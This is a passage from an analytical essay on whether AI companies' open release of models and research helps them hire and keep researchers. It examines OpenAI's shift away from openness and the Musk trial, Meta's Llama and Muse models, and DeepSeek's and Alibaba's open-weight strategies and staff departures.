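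The charter that OpenAI published that April gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. In it, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected these concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would become more important. Willison (2026) compared the company's yearly tax filings in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* and found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about building AI within a larger community and wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

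GPT-2 was the first large test of the new policy. OpenAI announced this language model, which wrote unusually coherent text, in February 2019 but released only a small version. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August while it and outside partners looked for signs of abuse. In August two Brown University graduate students released their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had built from what OpenAI had already disclosed. OpenAI published the full weights in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

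The staged release fits the safety explanation fairly well. OpenAI had warned ten months earlier that it might withhold research, it had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, and it released the model when the harm it feared did not appear. The students' copy showed that the delay could gain little time when outsiders could repeat the work cheaply.

But in March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, up to 100 times their investment for the first investors. Altman explained in a draft announcement that OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing and for "attracting and retaining talented people", and that the new structure would let it offer staff equity like a start-up's. OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time.

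OpenAI did not release the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's paid service, and in September OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI justified selling access by saying that the income would pay for research, that few organisations apart from large companies could run such a big model themselves, and that a service would let it respond to misuse by customers. The safety reason was real, but selling access was also the more profitable choice.

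When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. Its technical report attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was a more pressing reason than safety, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, although in 2016 he had called that openness the right strategy for the time being.

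Altman had meanwhile also come to see openness as a way to hinder competitors. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which Willison (2026) quotes, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a company known for open models, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email contained no argument about users' freedom, and the model he proposed would have been about two years behind OpenAI's best. OpenAI did not publish another open language model until the gpt-oss models of 2025, which Fortune (2025) described in advance as its first since GPT-2.

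### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI and said he had given it $38 million on the condition that it be open source and remain a non-profit. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but thought those purposes were consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission, and sent the case to a jury. The Decoder reported that Musk also argued in his complaint that OpenAI kept GPT-4 secret for commercial reasons and not for safety.

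At the trial in Oakland, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of a promise to Musk to "open-source everything", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The launch announcement supports him on this narrow point, since OpenAI had committed only to encouraging publication and sharing patents. Musk testified that he gave his money, time and reputation because of the non-profit and open-source mission. Sarah Eddy, another lawyer for OpenAI, replied that if he had really believed advanced AI required an open-source non-profit, he would have set up his own AI company, xAI, as one.

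KTVU's *Live updates*, a local station's running notes from the courtroom, record Brockman answering "No" when a lawyer asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there. That answer seems to conflict with OpenAI's early "About" page, which said it open-sourced software tools, and with its April 2016 release of OpenAI Gym, a free toolkit for training AI systems. Brockman may have understood the question to mean OpenAI's main models, or a qualification may be missing from the notes.

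The trial also covered a change in OpenAI's legal documents. In the certificate of incorporation it filed in December 2015, OpenAI said it would seek to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable". According to KTVU's notes on the closing arguments, OpenAI publicly amended the certificate in 2022 to remove "open source", and Altman's explanation was that OpenAI didn't want to accelerate its competitors. This could be a safety argument, if OpenAI feared a race, or a commercial one. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for two years by then, so it at least had a commercial motive. The words "when applicable" would also have let it withhold a model without amending the certificate.

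On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury, whose role was advisory, did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise, and the judge agreed with its finding and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

A post by Musk from September 2020, when Microsoft got its exclusive licence, had counted against him on timing. He wrote that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Local News Matters reported that at the trial a lawyer for Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, used the second remark to press him to agree that he had understood this at the time. Musk answered that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still free to release its technology to the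 public.

### Sincere policy or hiring device

If OpenAI's openness was sincere, its founders should have believed in it both privately and publicly, and ended it for the reasons they gave. There is reasonably good evidence for the first part. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person controlled an AI able to do most human work, and they objected to a structure that could give him that control. They risked losing their main donor by saying so, which suggests they were sincerely worried about concentrated power. Altman and Sutskever had also written about holding back dangerous technology well before OpenAI had anything to sell.

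The founders' stated reasons are less convincing as an explanation of why OpenAI stopped being open. Safety concerns explain why it delayed GPT-2, but not why it cited competition when it kept GPT-4's details secret, or why Altman wanted to use an open model to make it harder for rivals to raise money. OpenAI had told early readers that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but by 2023 it was doing something close to that.

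The second reading, that openness was a hiring device with a planned end, rests mainly on Sutskever's bracketed clause. Musk's remark that the "whole point" was to attract talent is weaker evidence, because he was talking about the announcement and its opening paragraphs. Sutskever's plan tied the end of openness to progress towards AI, without setting a date. OpenAI mentioned a similar condition to outsiders within months, which it had little reason to do if it meant to trick recruits.

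The most plausible account combines parts of both. The founders wanted to spread AI widely, expected to publish less as it became dangerous, and knew that publishing would help them hire in the meantime. They told recruits about the first two, at least in outline, and kept the third among themselves. Later they needed billions of dollars, which gave them a commercial reason to withhold their work, and their early promises had ruled out withholding it for that reason. A recruit who joined in 2016 because of the safety exception would have had little reason to object to how OpenAI released GPT-2, but good reason to object to how it released GPT-4.

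### What closing cost in staff

Most of OpenAI's 11 co-founders have left. The Information reports that Brockman and two others remain, and suggests that the rest grew tired of the chaos. Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, so they probably didn't leave because they wanted to release weights. These departures don't show how many less prominent researchers left because OpenAI stopped publishing, or how many candidates never applied for that reason. Estimating those numbers would require records of why people resigned or rejected offers, and a way to separate the effect of openness from that of the disputes over safety, money and Altman's leadership in the same years.

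OpenAI also changed what it offered staff as it became less open. From 2019 it could give them equity, which could make up for the lost appeal of open work and became very valuable. Joshua Achiam, an employee who had challenged Musk over safety at a staff meeting in 2018, told the court that his stake was worth more than $50 million. Even an engineer willing to give up $70,000 a year in pay to work openly would take about 700 years to forgo that much.

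## Meta: open research, Llama and the Muse models

Meta ran an open research laboratory for more than a decade and published the weights of its largest language models from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's founders had discussed the hiring benefits of openness mostly in private, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described them to investors. Meta then spent heavily to recruit researchers in 2025, kept its next flagship model closed, and resumed publishing weights in 2026. If openness was the main reason researchers joined Meta, its hiring should have suffered during the closed period.

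### LeCun's laboratory

In December 2013 Facebook announced a partnership with New York University (NYU) on a new centre for AI, as *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) reported. Facebook chose Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun was an NYU professor who had helped to develop the neural networks that recognise images. His laboratory became known as FAIR, which now stands for Fundamental AI Research.

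LeCun described the negotiations soon afterwards in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. When Facebook first approached him, he said he was happy at the university and suggested other people. He later told Zuckerberg that he would not leave NYU or New York, and Facebook agreed to both conditions. He did not mention a right to publish in the interview, but he may not have covered every term, and he was keeping his students and postdocs, whose careers depended on publishing.

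He was already thinking about recruitment, but in terms of location. He said that New York had people with experience in industrial research, and that some Europeans would move there but not to California.

By 2020 LeCun was giving openness much more credit. He told The Next Web (2020) that Facebook had given him something close to carte blanche to organise the laboratory, and he had made open research central to it from the start. FAIR published almost all its work and most of its code, data sets and tools, including PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. LeCun argued that influence over their field is part of scientists' reward, so the best would turn down an employer who told them "you can come here but you can't talk about what you do".

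This is mainly an argument about reputation, the r in the earlier formula, and it fits Sauermann and Roach's finding that more capable scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. But LeCun was too categorical, since OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many excellent researchers while keeping their best models secret. His argument also applies more to papers and tools than to weights. A company could let its scientists discuss their methods at conferences without releasing the finished model, and most of the scientists LeCun had in mind would presumably accept that.

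### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg gave his fullest business case for openness on 1 February 2024, in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). Meta was spending heavily on AI and expected to own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. Zuckerberg acknowledged that some people wondered how Meta gained from giving away what it built.

He answered that Meta had long published general infrastructure while keeping its products proprietary, and he classed the Llama models as infrastructure. He said outside feedback and scrutiny made open software safer and cheaper to run, which mattered to a company with that many chips. Open software also often became an industry standard, and if other companies built on Meta's tools, Meta could more easily bring their innovations into its products. He added that developers and researchers liked open source and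 wanted to work on open systems that many people would adopt, so openness "helps us recruit the best people".

Zuckerberg also argued that Meta lost little by publishing, because other open models would exist anyway and Meta's main advantages were its data and the way it built AI into its own apps. The accounts he was presenting support this. Advertising brought in $38.7 billion of Meta's $40.1 billion in revenue that quarter, so a competitor that downloaded Llama took almost nothing from Meta's sales. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he repeated the point in July 2024, writing that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sell access to closed models.

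Because Meta gave up little by publishing, it is difficult to infer how much Zuckerberg valued the recruiting benefit. Even a few extra engineers would have been reason enough to publish. He gave no hiring figures and did not rank recruiting against the other benefits. He was also defending very large spending to the people who would ultimately pay for it, so he had reason to mention every advantage he could. Sutskever's private email to his co-founders is better evidence of what an executive believed.

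Zuckerberg said people wanted to work on open systems "that will be widely adopted", a condition that mattered a year later. An open model that developers ignore does little for an engineer's reputation and is less satisfying to build, even for someone who believes in openness.

### Llama 4 and the offers of 2025

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Published, at first for approved researchers |
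| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published, with a restriction on very large companies |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Published |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published under a permissive licence |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, then published on 15 October |

Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out in April 2025. Meta had advertised a high position on a popular public ranking, but the version it entered was tuned differently from the one people could download. *Yann LeCun calls Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'* reports that LeCun later told the Financial Times the AI team had "fudged" some of the results. It also reports that Zuckerberg had grown frustrated with Llama's progress.

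Zuckerberg responded by hiring new leadership. Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of the deal. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta began recruiting researchers for it from competitors, including companies that keep their models closed.

Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was trying to keep those people, and a large figure made their loyalty look more impressive, so the number is safer to read as the top of the range than as a typical offer. Meta's own accounts confirm that the campaign was expensive but don't show what anyone received. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that technical hires over the past year, "particularly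 AI talent", had driven the growth in employee pay, excluding severance.

$100 million over four years is $25 million a year. Openness could compete with that only for a researcher whose v and r total that much, and it is hard to imagine many such researchers.

Meta was still the best-known American publisher of large models when it made these offers, so a recruit in June 2025 could reasonably have expected both the money and the chance to release weights. Yet Meta evidently didn't think openness would let it offer modest pay. It may have had to offer more because Llama 4 had damaged its reputation. Perhaps it would have had to offer even more if it had already been closed, but any saving from openness would be hard to detect in offers this large.

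Meta's offers to OpenAI staff are limited evidence of how openness affects the recruitment of other engineers. People who worked at OpenAI in 2025 had already accepted an employer that kept its best models secret, so on average they probably valued openness less than researchers at universities or non-profits did.

### How Meta closed its best model

On 30 July 2025, during the hiring campaign, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", by which he meant very capable AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", Nolan reported. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a good future with AI.

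In 2024 Zuckerberg had also said on a podcast that a large enough jump in capability might make a release unsafe, so the change was smaller than those two sentences suggest. Like OpenAI's founders, he had promised openness with an exception for safety. In the passages Nolan quotes, he gave no reason connected with recruitment.

LeCun meanwhile kept arguing for openness. In a documentary about his career, he said the real contest in AI was between open research and "the proprietary world", and only secondarily between countries. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun now has his own documentary* pointed out that Zuckerberg had recently suggested Meta might reconsider its approach to Llama.

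In November 2025 LeCun, Meta's most famous scientist, told colleagues he would leave to start his own company. Fortune (2025) wrote that his departure would be a significant turning point for Meta and the wider AI industry. He had other strong reasons to go, and Muse Spark was still five months away, so his remarks about secrecy don't establish that he left because Meta was becoming less open.

LeCun's main disagreement with Meta was scientific. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he explains why he thinks language models cannot lead to a full understanding of the physical world. A model can give a probability for each possible next word because the number of words is finite, but it can't do this for every possible next frame of a video, which contains too much unpredictable detail. LeCun wants to build systems that discard such detail and predict what remains. He says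 he now devotes all his efforts to this problem, and he is executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs (short for advanced machine intelligence). Meta was betting on language models, so he would have had a reason to leave even if it had released all of them.

LeCun also objected to the new management. He told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast but had no research experience and did not know "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher". That remark might refer partly to openness, since LeCun had said in 2020 that secrecy repels good scientists, but it could equally refer to deadlines, status or the choice of projects. He predicted that more staff would leave, but he had an interest in saying so, because the prediction would help a new laboratory hire Meta's staff.

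Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Life After Llama* describes it as Meta's first AI model in a year, ahead of competitors on some medical and visual tests but behind them in coding and in tasks where a model works independently through many steps. Meta kept the weights private. On the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta was therefore keeping its strongest model closed while telling job candidates and customers that it would publish others.

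One of Zuckerberg's arguments in 2024 was that Meta could give away Llama at little cost because it did not sell models. That argument had weakened by July 2026, when Meta was selling access to Muse Spark. Li told investors that this was one of two additional sources of revenue, alongside subscriptions. Advertising still brought in $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion in revenue, so the sums were small, but each model it gave away could now lose Meta some paying customers. Protecting the new business is a plausible motive for closing the model, although Zuckerberg had given safety as his reason for caution.

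Some developers were unhappy with the change. Osmani, a software engineer who collected reactions to the closed Muse Spark 1.1, wrote that many people experienced it as a loss because Llama had made open weights mainstream. He said he understood the decision and hoped Meta would revisit it. Meta had lost goodwill among developers who build with models, a group that employers also recruit from, but people disappointed with a product might still accept a job at the company.

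### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that it came with a permissive licence. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, here Muse Spark. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks", according to *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (Axios, 2026).

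Meta kept this promise about nine weeks later, on 15 October, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run it together, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By early December Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it as the best American open-weight model. Meta's developer site now lists Muse Spark 1.3, so the published weights are for an older version than the one Meta sells.

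Muse Spark Open's terms were also less generous than Glimmer's. Meta wrote of "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home", which resembles the first of the GNU Project's four freedoms. But it released the weights under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model and not free software. Those restrictions may reduce its value for recruitment, because the programmers Belenzon and Schankerman studied responded strongly to licences.

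In the October announcement, Meta wrote that it wanted everyone to have access to the best models, and that open releases help safety research advance across the field. It did not mention hiring. In an August essay, Zuckerberg had defended openness mainly as a protection against concentrated power. The Associated Press, Axios and Fortune did not report any argument about recruitment from the essay.

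His silence on hiring is weak evidence that he had stopped caring about it, because the essay was written for the public and policymakers, who have little interest in how Meta attracts engineers. In 2024 he had been talking to investors, and recruitment was a natural topic for them.

Outside observers also gave other explanations. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after weak models, reassure investors, stand out from closed competitors and win political support. Axios linked the return to open releases to Meta Superintelligence Labs now being up and running, which suggests that Meta had delayed those releases while it built the new division. This account also fits Zuckerberg's promise in April better than the idea that Meta abandoned openness and then regretted it.

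### Money, departures and the reversal

Meta assembled its new research team in a year when its commitment to openness was becoming less certain. It paid heavily to hire people while it was still publishing its best models, and Li's remarks in July 2026 suggest that it had continued to add AI researchers by the time it made Muse Spark a closed model. She did not separate hires made before April from later ones, and many of the most expensive hires joined in the summer of 2025. Even so, Meta staffed a leading laboratory without firmly promising to release its strongest work, which is fairly strong evidence that openness was not decisive for the most sought-after researchers.

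The departures are weaker evidence on the other side. LeCun valued openness, but his disagreement over language models is enough to explain why he left. Meta's total headcount can't show whether others left over secrecy, because the company announced a cut affecting about 8,000 employees in May 2026. A count of resignations among FAIR's researchers before and after April, with their reasons, would be far more useful, but Meta has not published one.

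The return to open weights may also have helped Meta with hiring. Luke Metz, a prominent OpenAI researcher, joined Meta two weeks later, as Fried reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). He had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after a period at the start-up Thinking Machines. Given how quickly he moved between laboratories, he may care about many things besides release policy, and his talks with Meta could easily have begun before August. Meta also has a long record of lavish offers, so this one hire is no reason to think that openness had changed the market.

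Zuckerberg's 2024 claim could still be true, because he said only that openness helped Meta recruit, not that people would refuse to join without it. A researcher choosing between two similar offers might still prefer the company that had released Muse Spark Open, especially if she doubted that a closed laboratory would ever let her show her work. Meta's behaviour suggests that it valued this advantage when openness required little sacrifice, but was prepared to do without it for its best model when it had other priorities.

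Nearly all the public evidence concerns a small group of famous researchers. Meta also employs thousands of engineers who build its training systems and tools, and their pay is closer to the range where ordinary differences in v could decide where someone works. FAIR's open projects, especially PyTorch, let many such people learn Meta's technology before they applied. Meta could close its largest model and keep that advantage because PyTorch remained open throughout.

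## DeepSeek: open release as a reason to join and stay

Zuckerberg listed recruitment as one of several benefits of openness. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has gone further, saying that openness helps hold his company together. He first said this in 2024, when DeepSeek was a small laboratory that depended on his hedge fund for money. He repeated it to investors in May 2026, after several well-known researchers had left. By then DeepSeek was also giving its staff stock options.

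### What Liang said in 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, a model so cheap to run that larger Chinese companies cut their prices in response. Two months later a publication of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr ran a long interview with Liang, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates and annotates. The interviewer asked what would protect the company if competitors copied the methods it published.

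Liang replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection, and that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which gained know-how and learned to innovate together as it worked. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said the company lost nothing by publishing models and papers. In his view, engineers felt a great sense of accomplishment when others followed their innovations, and a company that shared its work won respect and became more attractive.

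In the earlier formula, the sense of accomplishment adds to v, the pay an engineer would give up for openness itself, and the respect adds to r, the career value of visible work. But a company that relies on its team instead of secrets loses more when people leave. Competitors can also find people to approach in DeepSeek's papers, which list their contributors.

The interviewer asked Liang directly how DeepSeek could remain the first choice for people who build language models when it raised no money and he rarely spoke in public. Liang answered that DeepSeek worked on the hardest problems, which attract the best people most. He did not mention openness, and a closed laboratory could have given the same answer, so openness seems to have been a secondary attraction even in his own account.

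When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, Liang said DeepSeek would not do the same, because it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

### Whom DeepSeek hires

According to Liang, V2's developers were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. None had returned from abroad, although many Chinese competitors were eager to recruit people who had. He looked for passion and curiosity, and said his staff often cared more about doing research than making money.

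DeepSeek was therefore choosing people likely to have a high v. New graduates also gain a lot from visible work, at least until they are well known and competitors bid for them, as in the earlier example.

These young researchers had unusual freedom. Anyone could use the company's chips without approval, and managers added resources once an idea looked promising. One of V2's main innovations began as a young researcher's personal interest. He thought of a new design for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work. The design needed only 5 to 13 percent of the memory of the usual one. Because DeepSeek published it, researchers elsewhere could study and admire it.

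ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes a similar culture in 2026. Researchers rarely work overtime, and Liang tries to limit assigned tasks to half their time so they can spend the rest on whatever interests them. These conditions would appeal to researchers even if DeepSeek kept its models secret, so the effect of openness is hard to isolate.

DeepSeek now needs other kinds of employees too. In June 2026 it announced plans to at least double its staff in every department (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*, 2026). In September it advertised about 150 more jobs for people with two to ten years' experience (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*, 2026), none of them research posts (Tao, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, 2026). Liang's 2024 argument probably applies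 less well to these engineers, because experienced engineers usually have better-paid alternatives than students do, and keeping servers running brings less public credit than inventing a new attention mechanism.

### The leaked investor meeting

In 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outsiders for the first time. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, put the total at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. During the fundraising he held a closed meeting with investors, and a transcript of it spread online in July.

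The transcript is probably genuine, but its wording is unreliable. For *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a National Business Daily report, 李 and 温 (2026) checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. The institution confirmed that the meeting took place in May and the content was authentic. In 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), the version on the business site Huxiu, the editors warn that speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI then edited it, so names, figures and phrases may be wrong. They had not heard the recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text to them.

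Huxiu's version of the passage on employees appears to contain an error. It has Liang describe "not open-sourcing" as a way of giving up profit for the benefit of others, which makes little sense in context. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese publication elsewhere, lists 52 remarks that the publication collected from several sources, and has "open source" instead. In that version, Liang said that openness means giving up some profit, which gives employees a sense of achievement and makes the company more cohesive.

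As an example, Liang said that DeepSeek had launched one model at a high price because it feared too much demand, and that the team was unhappy. When he cut the price to a quarter, many employees cheered in the company's group chat. He also told the investors that his vision for the company required openness, and that he could not organise people without that vision. He contrasted DeepSeek with Zhipu, a Chinese competitor whose openness, he said, felt forced.

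Liang expected DeepSeek to keep publishing. 刘 (2026), in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, a report for the business news service Yicai, reports that he said even its strongest models would most likely be open, which is slightly weaker than his flat promise of 2024. He also said that DeepSeek released the same models it used in its own service. Its engineers can therefore show outsiders their current work, whereas the weights Meta publishes are older than the version it sells.

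Liang said the one interest he could not give up was a stable team. He was sure that DeepSeek would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) if people stayed, and by AGI he roughly meant an AI that can learn continually and do what people can. He called losing staff the company's biggest risk, but said the stock options employees received around the funding round had greatly reduced it. He did not credit openness with the same effect.

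### How DeepSeek earns money from models it gives away

DeepSeek's main income comes from businesses that pay to use its models on DeepSeek's servers. According to ChinaTalk's account of the meeting, DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets companies run them on their own machines without paying. Liang nevertheless thought that this year's revenue from businesses could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

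Liang sets prices so that a server pays for itself in about ten months. For example, a server that costs 100,000 yuan would earn 10,000 yuan a month after running costs. If it lasted five years, it would earn 600,000 yuan, six times its price, which is presumably what he meant by a sixfold profit. If it lasted only three, it would earn 3.6 times its price.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and sell access to the model, but Liang argued that outsiders can't run it as cheaply. If serving a request costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and an outsider 20, the outsider can't compete when DeepSeek charges 6 yuan, but could undercut it if it charged 100. Liang therefore said openness doesn't hurt the business as long as DeepSeek accepts a moderate profit.

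This argument depends on DeepSeek staying much more efficient than everyone else. An outsider whose cost was 3 yuan could undercut the price of 6. A rich competitor could also sell at a loss. Something like this happened in 2024, when larger companies matched DeepSeek's prices even though Liang believed their costs were much higher.

Openness also limits how much DeepSeek can charge in the long run. Liang told investors that demand would hardly change if he doubled his prices, so DeepSeek could nearly double its revenue in the short run. But higher prices would make it easier for outsiders to compete using DeepSeek's weights. Liang's 2024 remark that openness costs nothing is therefore true only for a company that doesn't want the higher profit. Shareholders may want that profit, and DeepSeek could list on the Shanghai stock exchange as early as 2027, according to *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026),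 a report for the investment news service PEdaily.

### Who left, and what changed

In the months before the funding round, DeepSeek lost several of its best-known researchers. Luo Fuli joined the electronics company Xiaomi in November 2025, and Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent at the end of that year. Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026, and Guo Daya moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in April. Liang described ByteDance to investors as a company with closed models, so openness was evidently not enough to keep Guo at DeepSeek.

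冯 adds that departures were not especially common among the contributors listed on DeepSeek's papers, and that few people have left since the first funding round. DeepSeek was already publishing its models when the four researchers left, so its openness can't explain why fewer people left afterwards, and the options are a better explanation.

The options could be worth a great deal. DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees, and by November investors valued it at more than 500 billion yuan. If 500 employees equally shared options over 5 percent of the company, each would hold 50 million yuan on paper, before the cost of exercising them. The best-paid AI specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The actual option plan may be quite different in size, but even 1 percent would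 give each person 10 million yuan.

Investors also have less reason to recruit DeepSeek's staff. Tencent, which had hired Wang a few months earlier, put 10 billion yuan into the first round, so taking more of the team would damage its own investment. Liang had told investors how much stability mattered to him, and Feng's report describes this as a request not to poach.

Liang didn't think money was the only reason people stayed. He told investors that if the most senior people stayed, others would stay even with fewer options, because they wanted to work somewhere that could achieve AGI. In 2024 he had also cited the difficulty and importance of the work. Openness may still help by making that work visible, but he has never said how many people would leave if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

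Within a year, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models. About 30 of them went to Tencent. But Seed is much larger than DeepSeek, so these numbers don't show that Seed's staff were more likely to leave than DeepSeek's.

### Alibaba's open models and their departing leaders

Alibaba's experience is better evidence that openness may fail to keep people. Its Qwen models had been downloaded more than 600 million times when their technical lead, Lin Junyang, resigned in March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Did Alibaba just kneecap its powerful Qwen AI team?*. Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of training, left at the same time. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* reported that the head of Qwen's coding models had already gone to Meta in January, three months before Meta launched the closed Muse Spark.

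Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, reaffirmed the company's open-source strategy as he accepted Lin's resignation, CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported. Lin seems to have objected to how the company organised the work. Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* reported that Alibaba planned to split his team into separate groups for different stages of training, which would have reduced his role, while Lin thought those stages should be closer together. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* reported that computing power was also short, and that Wu apologised to staff for communicating poorly about it.

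In 2023, large Chinese companies were debating whether to release their models openly. Former employees credited Lin and his predecessor, Zhou Chang, with pushing Alibaba to do so, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Zhou later left for ByteDance. Both men presumably valued openness more than most engineers do, yet both left a company that practised it.

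Openness may even have made it easier for Lin to leave. He has since founded an AI company in Shanghai, and investors could judge him by models that people all over the world had used. Openness helps a company recruit ambitious people, but they may have to leave to benefit from the recognition it brings them.

DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish their models, so openness doesn't explain why DeepSeek's team was more stable than Alibaba's in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek's researchers had more freedom over their work, and they stood to gain a lot from their stock options if they stayed.

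### Pride, national ambition and users' rights

DeepSeek's MIT licence is more generous than Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open. It gives users most of the legal permissions that free-software advocates want, although the weights alone don't let them study or rebuild the whole training process. Liang's reasons for granting those permissions are quite different from Stallman's.

In 2024 Liang said that Chinese companies had spent more than 30 years using technology others had developed, and that China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". Some programmers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey similarly said they wanted to give something back, but Liang was talking about a whole country's obligation. He wanted Chinese engineers to produce original work and foreign engineers to build on it. A patriotic engineer might find this a strong reason to join DeepSeek, even without caring much about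 software licences.

Liang cares about users, but mainly about whether they can afford AI. He said in 2024 that AI should be accessible and affordable to everyone, and his employees cheered a price cut. The GNU Project would object even to a cheap service if users could not change the program behind it.

Liang also argued that a monopoly on AI would fail. He told investors that AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, and that no company could keep so much for itself because competitors willing to take less would defeat it. Stallman, by contrast, objects to such power because it is unjust. Liang's argument would give a company no reason to stay open if it found a way to sustain a monopoly. He had moral reasons too, saying that DeepSeek began with great goodwill towards the world, but he did not present openness as something each user has a right to.

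ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never came up during the four hours. Liang was speaking to investors, who mostly wanted to know about chips, revenue and strategy, so his silence doesn't show that he thinks AGI is safe. But he described a future stage when AI systems would develop their own successors, which was an obvious moment to mention the risk of losing control. He presented this stage as a gradual process that would make the remaining research easier.

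Unlike OpenAI's founders and Zuckerberg, Liang did not mention safety as a reason to limit openness in either the interview or the meeting. Engineers who want to publish therefore have less reason to worry that DeepSeek will close its models over safety concerns, though outsiders can be less confident that it would withhold a dangerous one.

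## American open-model laboratories and the competition for researchers

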